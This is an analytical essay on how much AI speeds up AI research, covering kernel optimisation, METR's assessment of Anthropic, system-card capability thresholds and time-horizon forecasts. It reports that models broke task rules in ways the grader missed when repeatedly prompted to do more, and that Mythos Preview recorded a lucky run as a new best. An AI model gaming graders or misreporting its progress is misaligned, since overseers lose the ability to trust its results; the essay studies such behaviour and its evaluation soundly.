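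The essay also argues that kernel work can't produce exponential progress for long, because a chip can't exceed its peak arithmetic rate. If a training run uses 40% of that rate, perfect software could make it 2.5 times as fast, but further gains would require changing the hardware or the training method.

Engineers never run out of this work, because new hardware keeps creating more. In the essay's example, a company uses 60% of its chips' peak rate. It buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers the figure to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the software and get back to 60%, which makes the system 1.5 times as fast, but an outsider sees only that the company has more chips and uses them as well as before. Better kernels may therefore be necessary to keep progress at its usual pace, even if they never speed it up.

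### The apple-picking model

If an agent can improve a kernel that experts have already tuned, a company might hope to get steady progress by running the agent for longer. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this may fail. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples. Agents pick faster for the same money but can only reach the low ones, which make up a share λ of the total. If a company spends $x_H$ on people and $x_A$ on agents, who find improvements at rates $r_H$ and $r_A$, the share still unfound is

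$$\lambda e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}+(1-\lambda)e^{-r_Hx_H}.$$

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the improvements and a first round of work finds 95% of those. That leaves 62% of all improvements unfound. A second round of the same size reduces this only to 60.1%, and further rounds achieve almost nothing. When people take over, each dollar spent on their work removes the same proportion of what remains as it would have without the agents, so the agents have moved the project forward once without making later progress any faster.

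The cheapest plan in this model is to use agents first and switch to people when a dollar spent on either would yield the same improvement. If agents find the improvements within their reach ten times as fast as people do for the same money, the company in the example should switch when agents have found five-sixths of them.

If a stronger language model raises λ from 40% to 60%, agents can make another fifth of the improvements, and they quickly do. The equation therefore predicts a series of jumps, although Cunningham and Shetty expect them to blur into a fairly smooth line because companies release models so often. The equation doesn't account for people's discoveries giving agents new things to improve. It also leaves out the help that AI gives people, so it can't describe everything that AI does for a company's research.

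The model doesn't rule out runaway progress either. In a second version, the improvements that agents find are improvements to AI itself, and each one raises the next generation's reach by an amount β. If *f*(λ) is the density of improvements just above the agents' current reach, progress sustains itself without people when

$$\beta f(\lambda)>1.$$

Progress can accelerate from one generation of agents to the next even if every generation hits diminishing returns. This happens if being able to find slightly harder improvements yields enough new ones to make a larger gain in ability possible in the next generation. Nobody knows enough about how many improvements exist at each level of difficulty to say whether this condition holds.

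### Two public tests

Entrants in the nanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon, cut the time to train a small GPT-2 model from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about 1.4 minutes by early 2026, over 77 successive records. Four of the recent records are credited jointly to a person and an AI system.

Cunningham and Shetty give the size of two of these AI contributions. One replaced slow Python loops with calls to a faster library and saved about 1.2%. The other fused two GPU operations, the standard kernel improvement described earlier, and saved about 0.9%. Together they make up about 0.6% of the total improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

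However, a simple change can have a large effect if it comes early enough. Adopting FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing efficient attention code, made training 30% faster, and combining two other known techniques gave a 32% gain. Both gains were larger than the 21% from Muon, which was original research. Muon has proved more useful outside the contest, where developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted it. A kernel tuned for a tiny model on eight particular chips is less likely to be useful elsewhere.

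The speedrun fits the apple-picking model but doesn't test it well. The AI systems joined after people had removed most of the waste, so fewer easy gains were left. Four records are too few for a comparison with people's later entries, and public information doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much compute the successful ones used.

A second test began with a less polished program. In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly changes the training code of a small language model. Each trial trains the model for about five minutes on one H100, and the agent keeps the change if the result improves. Over about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy said he hadn't found these changes by hand and that their gains added up.

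This is a much larger overall gain than AlphaEvolve's 1%, partly because the agent could change any part of the training code, whereas AlphaEvolve's kernel could have saved at most about 5%. But most of the successful changes that Cunningham and Shetty describe were small adjustments to settings. One changed the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights, which probably picks out a lucky run instead of improving the method. Karpathy didn't consider the work groundbreaking research.

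From such cases, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents could improve a well-tuned algorithm by as much as a professional would in "about 1 week", though elsewhere in the paper they say "around a month". Either way, running the same agent twice wouldn't double the improvement.

These estimates describe the models of early 2026. The paper quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped solve about 50 of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, with some 600 left. He said the next big advance in models might solve "a few more". OpenAI's October release, described earlier, went far beyond that. This fits the prediction that each stronger model brings a jump, but it also shows that the range of problems agents can solve can grow much faster than the paper's examples suggest.

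### Twice the pace at Anthropic

A company's overall pace of AI development might hardly change if agents' gains soon run out. The best evidence that the pace can change comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and workforce, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

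The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general index of benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

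The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the data from released models alone could reflect a single jump with no lasting change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) Adding more recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz also says METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so they were probably not just confirming what they already believed.

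METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but calls the figure very uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the faster pace began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

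Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's public and private accounts also differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares a public statement from August, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2", with the private version of the same report. The private version called it plausible that the true figure was above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

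### What a doubling requires

Amdahl's law applies to researchers as well as chips. By Anthropic's count, its average contributor merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and is now eight times as fast, while other work takes as long as before. The same mix of work then gets done only 1.8 times as fast. Researchers can do better by changing the mix, for example by running an experiment instead of debating whether to run it. A standard economic formula that allows for this gives a speedup of √8, or about 2.8. Both figures are too high if much of the extra code is padding or does little for research.

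Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from an assumed doubling in the pace of overall progress to how much faster researchers must be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In her model, progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithmic progress has sped up, its pace must have tripled for the overall pace to double.

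Better algorithms in turn require researchers and computing power for experiments. If progress is proportional to the square root of each, tripling algorithmic progress with no extra computing power requires researchers to work nine times as fast. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner when people look for them faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a similar speedup from AI, about 12 times, but self-reports are weak evidence.

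Extra computing power for experiments would make the required speed-up smaller. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

$$\text{software progress}\propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45},$$

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for research. Doubling progress through labour alone requires 3.5 times as much of it. If computing power doubles as well, doubling the labour is enough. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its research computing as AI made its researchers more productive, and that counting this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than 50%.

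The disagreement is partly about what to credit for the gain. If Anthropic used more chips for research because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, AI indirectly caused some of the gain from those chips. Tadepalli's calculation still matters for predictions, because a company that can't get more chips would see a smaller acceleration.

### Google's report and its chief's remarks

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development. It adds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

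AI's share of the coding had nevertheless grown quickly. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes made with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. If those people are the bottleneck, Amdahl's law would predict this combination of a large change in one part of the work and little change overall.

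In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. His remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI could contribute a lot to each new model while the overall pace stays the same, if progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas became harder to find. The situation may also have changed since the report. The News International's report of the interview includes no estimate from him of the size of the effect. The company released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but more frequent releases don't prove faster improvement.

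The difference between Google and Anthropic may be real, or it may only reflect different measurements. METR's figure for Anthropic covers well-specified tasks, while Google judged its research and development as a whole. Google also assessed itself, whereas outsiders assessed Anthropic.

### The share due to kernels

None of these assessments says how much of the acceleration comes from kernels. The nearest available figure is a guess about progress in general, from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Karpathy's nanochat, a small open program for training a chatbot, matches GPT-2's performance for about $73. Training GPT-2 itself cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. The essay suggests how this 600-fold fall might break down:

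| Source of the saving | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better training data | 8 | 33% |

Kernels belong in the third row, along with shorter number formats and better ways of dividing work among chips, so their share would be less than 14%. The breakdown is only meant to be plausible, and its author has no experience training language models. It also covers seven years in which people did most of the work, so it can't show what AI-written kernels have added since 2025.

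Tadepalli's formula gives another rough check, because a faster kernel has the same effect on research as extra computing power. If all of a company's experiments took 1% less time, as Gemini's training did, software progress would be only about 0.5% faster. In the Alibaba tests described earlier, the best agent-written kernel beat the deployed one by 31%. If agents could do this for every kernel in every experiment, which is a more generous assumption, the company would have 1.31 times as much effective computing power, and software progress would be about 13% faster. The same kernels would also make its main training runs 1.31 times as fast, but this would be a one-time gain. These improvements would be worth a great deal of money, but they are much smaller than the doubling that METR estimates for Anthropic.

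The calculation counts only the chip time that kernels save. Agents that write kernels also save engineers' time and may make it practical to test designs that would otherwise run too slowly. The data METR saw at Anthropic included internal measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, which might show a larger role for kernels, but the public version of the assessment doesn't establish whether they do.

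## What does a high kernel score show in a safety assessment?

Developers have used kernel problems to assess how dangerous a model is, even though faster kernels probably add little to a company's overall pace of research. They use the kernel score as a proxy for whether the model could automate AI research, which is much harder to test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 (the developer's published account of the model's abilities and risks) warns that if AI did most AI research, progress could become so fast that current ways of assessing and controlling risks would stop working. A model that can do AI research may also be able to do other kinds of research and work for long periods without supervision.

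Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, therefore includes a threshold for automated research. When Opus 4.5 came out, a model crossed the threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. In the third version of the policy, from February 2026, the threshold is met if a model can substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

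### Ruling research ability out

Before Opus 4.5, Anthropic relied on a set of automated tasks, including kernel optimisation, to show that its models were below the threshold. A model that could do a researcher's job should also be able to speed up a kernel, so failing the kernel task is good evidence that a model can't do the job. Passing is much weaker evidence that it can, because a model may be able to speed up a kernel without being able to do the rest of the job.

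Such a test also loses its value as models improve. By Bayes' rule, when a model passes,

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{can automate research})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{cannot})}.$$

Suppose there is a 5% chance beforehand that a model can automate research, and 99% of models with that ability would pass a test for it. If only 10% of models without the ability pass, a failure lowers the chance to about 0.06% and a pass raises it to 34%. But if 95% of them pass, a pass raises the chance only to 5.2%. Anthropic calls a test saturated when most models without the ability also pass, and wrote that its tests were at or near this point for Opus 4.5.

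A model's failure on a test is informative only if the test drew out its best performance. Anthropic's kernel scores show that this is hard to ensure.

### From speed-ups to hours of work

In the kernel task, the model receives a program and has to make it run faster. Anthropic runs the task several times for each model and publishes the best speed-up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 estimates that a person would need about one hour to achieve a 4-fold speed-up, eight hours for 200-fold and 40 hours for 300-fold.

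On this scale, a speed-up of 4 corresponds to one hour of human work, 200 to eight hours, and 300 to 40 hours. A program that originally took one second would take 5 milliseconds at a speed-up of 200 and 3.3 milliseconds at 300, so a small difference in running time can become a large difference in hours. The scale stops at 300, so scores of 399 and 449 both mean only "more than 40 hours".

These hours are also spent tuning one program against a timer, which doesn't require deciding which research question is worth a week of work. A speed-up of several hundred times is possible only because the starting program is very slow.

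Opus 4.5's best speed-up was 252×. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached only 190× in the same standard scaffold, although Anthropic describes it as an upgrade in almost all cases. Linear interpolation between the published estimates would equate these speed-ups to about 25 hours of work for Opus 4.5 and just under eight for Opus 4.6.

That doesn't show that the newer model was worse at kernels, because the published score depends on the best of the 30 attempts Anthropic gave Opus 4.6. Suppose two equally good models each have a 3% chance per attempt of beating 250. Over 30 attempts, each has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, so in almost half of all comparisons one model will succeed and the other will fail. Averages would be steadier, but Anthropic reports only that both models averaged more than 100. It also writes that Opus 4.6 scored "substantially higher" on the task than earlier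 models. This could be true of its typical attempts, although the Opus 4.5 card has nearly the same sentence about that model.

Opus 4.6 scored 427 with an experimental scaffold, which moved its result from under eight hours to over 40 on Anthropic's scale. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools had been limiting the model. Such dependence on the scaffold is a serious weakness in a test meant to rule out an ability, because 190 could have been mistaken for the model's limit if nobody had tried another scaffold. It also makes models hard to compare. Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model from April 2026, scored 399 in the standard scaffold, less than Opus 4.6 scored in the experimental one.

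A scaffold can also raise a score illegitimately. Anthropic dropped two other versions of the task, which banned certain optimisations. Its scaffold repeatedly prompted the models with the question of whether they could do more, and this often led them to break the rules in ways that the grader didn't reject. The scores therefore measured both skill and a tendency to disobey instructions.

### The case of Mythos Preview

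In the system card for Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, Anthropic writes that the model "exceeds top human performance thresholds on all these tasks", but the card's own results include an exception. On a task that involves writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, the model passed 77.2% of the harder tests, below the 90% threshold. Still, the tasks as a group could no longer show that a model was unable to automate research, and Anthropic did not use them for its decision.

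Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The main reason was that staff had used versions of the model since late February, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and observing their research. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffold.

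Anthropic also published examples of the model's mistakes, two of which involve the kind of work a kernel score is supposed to measure. In one, Mythos Preview finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code. It recorded a lucky run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the program typically took 7.58. In the other, a user asked for a tutorial on adapting GPU optimisations to a different type of AI chip. The tutorial included a function that didn't exist, and the user was still finding errors after asking twice for a fact-check. So the model could produce a very fast program without being reliable at measuring its own progress or explaining related code. Anthropic picked these examples from reports of problems, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

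A model might also cross the threshold without replacing researchers, if it had one narrow skill that sped up everything else. Anthropic considered this unlikely, because companies already devote so much talent and computing power to improving their models. It expected staff to notice any specialised skill strong enough to do this. The estimates in the previous section support this view for kernels.

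It was harder to tell whether AI had already doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores was rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where you divide the earlier models from the later ones. Interviews with the staff involved suggested that the gains Anthropic could identify came from human research, without much help from AI. The interviews are Anthropic's most direct evidence, but it shared the details only with external reviewers.

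Anthropic adds that the index measures past progress, and Mythos Preview can't have caused the progress that went into building it. But because the index only measures past progress, it also can't show how much the model will speed up work on its successors.

Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take productivity gains roughly ten times as large. The estimated speedup depends heavily on the formula. In Cotra's model, described in the previous section, a fourfold productivity gain makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. Tadepalli's formula, which covers only software, implies that a fourfold increase in research labour would more than double the pace of software progress. Neither result applies directly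 if the staff's estimates cover only the tasks on which AI helped them most.

Anthropic's remaining argument is that early claims of large gains did not hold up. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited the model with making several major research contributions on its own. Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Some apparent discoveries were competent execution of a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it investigated only positive claims and could have missed contributions that people had underrated.

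In an external test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights behind an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to do the same. But the model was poor at judging the quality of its own ideas and drew overconfident conclusions. Like kernel work, the task had a clear goal and fairly quick feedback, so it may have been unusually suitable for AI.

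### METR's review

In May 2026 METR published a review of an earlier version of Anthropic's case, which had appeared in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued there that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR judged the evidence inadequate.

METR's main criticisms were of a staff survey. It thought the survey had too few participants, poor framing and answer options that were too coarse, and it cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

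In a survey reported in the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic asked 16 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if its scaffold and tools improved. Five initially thought this was likely or already possible. Anthropic then contacted all five and found that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported a final count of zero. Because Anthropic questioned only those five again, the follow-up could lower the count but not raise it.

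METR's other main objection was that the February report had overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field.

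The lack of public reports would be weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had given that model to only a few partners, so outsiders had fewer chances to notice what it could do.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote an updated review to cover the changes, but it recommended reading the original review. The Mythos Preview card, published a month before METR's review, had already considered whether AI could speed up research without automating it. The later cards also draw on a wider range of evidence than a staff survey.

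### After the tests saturated

Anthropic continued to publish the automated scores for a while so that people could compare models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July. The table lists six models in order of their kernel scores in the standard scaffold.

| Model | Kernel speed-up | Speed-up of language-model training code | Forecasting error (lower is better) | Harder compiler tests passed |
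|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 190 | 34 | 5.80 | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | 252 | 17 | 5.71 | 69.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 372 | 51 | 4.78 | 70.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 399 | 52 | 4.55 | 77.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 431 | 70 | 4.51 | 85.3% |
| Opus 5 | 449 | 69 | 5.68 | 80.9% |

Excluding Opus 5, the kernel scores rank the models in the same order as the forecasting and compiler scores, so kernel skill was a good guide to skill at these other checkable tasks. Opus 5 has the best kernel score, but its forecasts were worse than those of Opus 4.7 and missed the 40-hour threshold of 5.3.

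Six models from one company are too few to establish how well kernel scores predict other scores. The kernel ranking also depends on the scaffold, since counting Opus 4.6's score of 427 would move it from last to third.

Anthropic also tried Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on a longer project without such a convenient score. The models had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts. In one, it gave up on distinguishing between the two proteins and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and went silent for the last eight hours. Anthropic writes that Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to show which model is better at such projects, but the record kernel score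 did not predict these failures.

Anthropic had stopped running these automated research tasks on its new models by 1 September, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.) One replacement is CoBench, which tests how well a model can diagnose real problems that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. The model receives the code, logs, documents and internal messages as they stood at the time, and another model compares its diagnosis with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

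CoBench is closer to a researcher's daily work than speeding up a single program is, but interpreting its scores still requires judgement. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, but Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. One possible explanation is that Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations.

METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic includes the findings in the card. The model was particularly impressive on a restricted version of the nanoGPT speedrun, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks. The model was below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual arguments. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 was especially strong where feedback was clear and plentiful, but probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. METR also suspected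 that the staff who reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview had overestimated it.

The announcement of the next model, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), emphasises finished projects. It lists three working electronic devices, solutions to two open problems in black-hole physics and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. This range is much stronger evidence of broad ability than any kernel score. But a list of successes chosen by the developer doesn't show how often the model fails or how much the developer's engineers helped.

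Whether such a model can dangerously accelerate research remains disputed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the new system card's treatment of automated research under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". METR's later estimate of a doubled pace puts Anthropic close to its own example of dramatic acceleration, whereas Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant acceleration at Google. A higher kernel score would do little to settle the dispute, which is about how much AI speeds up a whole research programme.

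### What a capability claim should state

Interpreting a score requires knowing the task, the baseline, the scaffold, the budget, any test on held-out configurations, and the scope of the conclusion. Anthropic's system cards provide only some of these details for Mythos Preview's score of 399.

| Detail | What Anthropic's cards provide |
|---|---|
| Task | One kernel problem, the "hard" version, with no description of the program or chip |
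| Baseline | A supplied kernel, with no comparison against an expert's tuned version |
| Scaffold | The company's standard one |
| Budget | Best of several attempts, with no stated limit on tokens or time |
| Held-out test | None reported |
| Scope | The score is for comparing models and played no part in the threshold decision |

Claims that a model can't do something need the same details. "Opus 4.6 can't reach a speed-up of 200" would have seemed correct in the standard scaffold, but the model did reach that speed-up in the experimental one.

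The statement that Mythos Preview "exceeds top human performance thresholds on all these tasks" omits most of this information, and the compiler result contradicts it. A more careful version would be:

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's best program on Anthropic's hard kernel task was 399 times as fast as the starting code. Anthropic used its standard scaffold and took the best of several attempts, but doesn't state a token or time limit. It estimates that a person would need about 40 hours to reach a speed-up of 300. It reports no comparison with an expert's tuned kernel and no tests on other input sizes or chips. The model also passed the 40-hour threshold on a forecasting task, but missed it on a compiler task, where it passed 77.2% of the harder tests and needed 90%. All three tasks are scored automatically, so the results don't show whether the model can choose research questions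 or judge its own findings.

Anthropic could fill one of the gaps with little extra work by running the finished program on input sizes that the model never timed, much as Gallego did.

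## What do uneven abilities imply for forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters use results like kernel scores to predict what later models will do. Some treat superhuman kernel work as an early sign that AI will soon do AI research. Others think such forecasts predict too much progress because they rely on tasks that a program can grade, unlike most research. The two sides mostly accept the same test results but disagree about how far trends on these tasks extend to work that a program can't grade.

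### Two arguments

The case for an early sign runs like this:

1. General-purpose models already beat most experts at writing kernels.
2. Kernel work is part of AI research and uses skills that other parts need, such as reading unfamiliar code, guessing what is wrong and testing the guess.
3. Models master short, easily checked tasks first, and longer and messier ones follow at a fairly steady pace.
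4. The rest of AI research consists of such longer and messier tasks.
5. So models will be able to do most AI research within a few years.

Some people add that AI would then improve itself faster and faster. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's assessment of Anthropic, described earlier, as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, but as only moderate evidence for runaway progress. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

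The opposing argument also has five steps:

1. Forecasts rest mainly on tasks that a program can score.
2. Models do better on these tasks than on comparable work without a score, partly because developers can train on them.
3. Most of a researcher's work has no score. It includes choosing a question, judging whether a result matters and knowing what colleagues have already tried.
4. Models improve more slowly at this unscored work.
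5. So a forecast based on the scored tasks gives too early a date.

The claim about slower improvement matters more than it may seem to. Suppose the tasks that models can handle in real research are *g* times shorter than the ones they can handle in tests, but both lengths double every *d* months. Real research then lags by

$$d\,\log_2 g$$

months. With a 33-fold gap and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the lag is 18 months. Only a gap that keeps growing would put automated research off for much longer.

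### METR's time horizons

The main evidence for a steady pace is METR's measure of time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people a time *t*, the model's chance of success is roughly

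$$P=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}.$$

Here *h* is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty by the hours a person would need, and a model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster.

In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR put the doubling time at seven months. At that pace, the horizon would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. Instead, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Extrapolating the old trend would therefore have underestimated progress on checkable tasks.

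The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. When METR revised its tasks in January (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it estimated would take them eight hours or more. When ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend to allow for errors in the human times (*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, 2026), the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The recalculation could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also affect the doubling time.

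METR does not present its tasks as typical work. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole product than when an automatic test does. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

For the November update METR also tested judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A test like this needs arguments that people have already rated. METR (2026) used a set of conceptual arguments, probably already rated by people, when it examined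 Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

In evaluation design, the best models were graded "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", though that bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR in practice. Models have therefore improved at a task with slow and unclear feedback, but two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

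### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report subtitled "The jagged frontier", uses evidence from the work that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October, agents completed without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35%.

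METR's curve converts these shares into rough horizons. With each band placed at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), the horizon for 50% success rose from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, while the horizon for 80% success rose only from 13 minutes to 16. The table's last column shows how long each horizon would take to reach a working month (167 hours) if its trend continued.

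| Measure | Latest horizon | Doubling time | Time until a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's checkable tasks, 50% success | 27 hours | 3.6 months | 9 or 10 months |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks, 50% success | 2.2 hours | 5 months | 2.6 years |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks, 80% success | 16 minutes | 19 months | 14 years |

The last two rows use the same four percentages, yet one suggests automated research before 2030 and the other around 2041. The fourteen-year figure is the least reliable because neither band contains tasks shorter than two hours, so agents' performance on a 16-minute task has to be extrapolated from much longer ones. OpenAI also changed its method for this comparison and cautions that researchers may have changed the tasks they assigned.

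Even so, the 50% figures count against the strongest version of the overshoot argument. The horizon for delegated work is about 12 times shorter than for METR's tasks, but it has been growing at a comparable rate.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents can evidently do some tasks of that length, but the October figures show that they needed help with, or failed at, nearly two-thirds of tasks lasting four to eight hours.

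### Why the two measures differ

METR writes self-contained tasks with a clear test of success, whereas a researcher's request at OpenAI may depend on a conversation from the week before or on a program with undocumented quirks.

The hours also differ because METR's testers know little about the project before they start. METR thinks its times are probably longer than those of professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs. If an insider needs two hours for a task that takes a newcomer eight, METR's 27 hours would be less than seven hours of an insider's time. The 12-fold gap would then shrink to about threefold, if OpenAI's estimates of human effort assume an insider.

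People also choose which tasks to delegate, which can bias the overall success rate as a measure of progress. Suppose agents' success rises from 40% to 60% on routine tasks and from 5% to 20% on difficult ones. Encouraged, researchers raise the difficult share of the tasks they delegate from 20% to 70%. The overall success rate then falls from 33% to 32%, even though the agents have improved at both kinds of task. The overall rate can also overstate progress if researchers learn which requests fail and stop making them.

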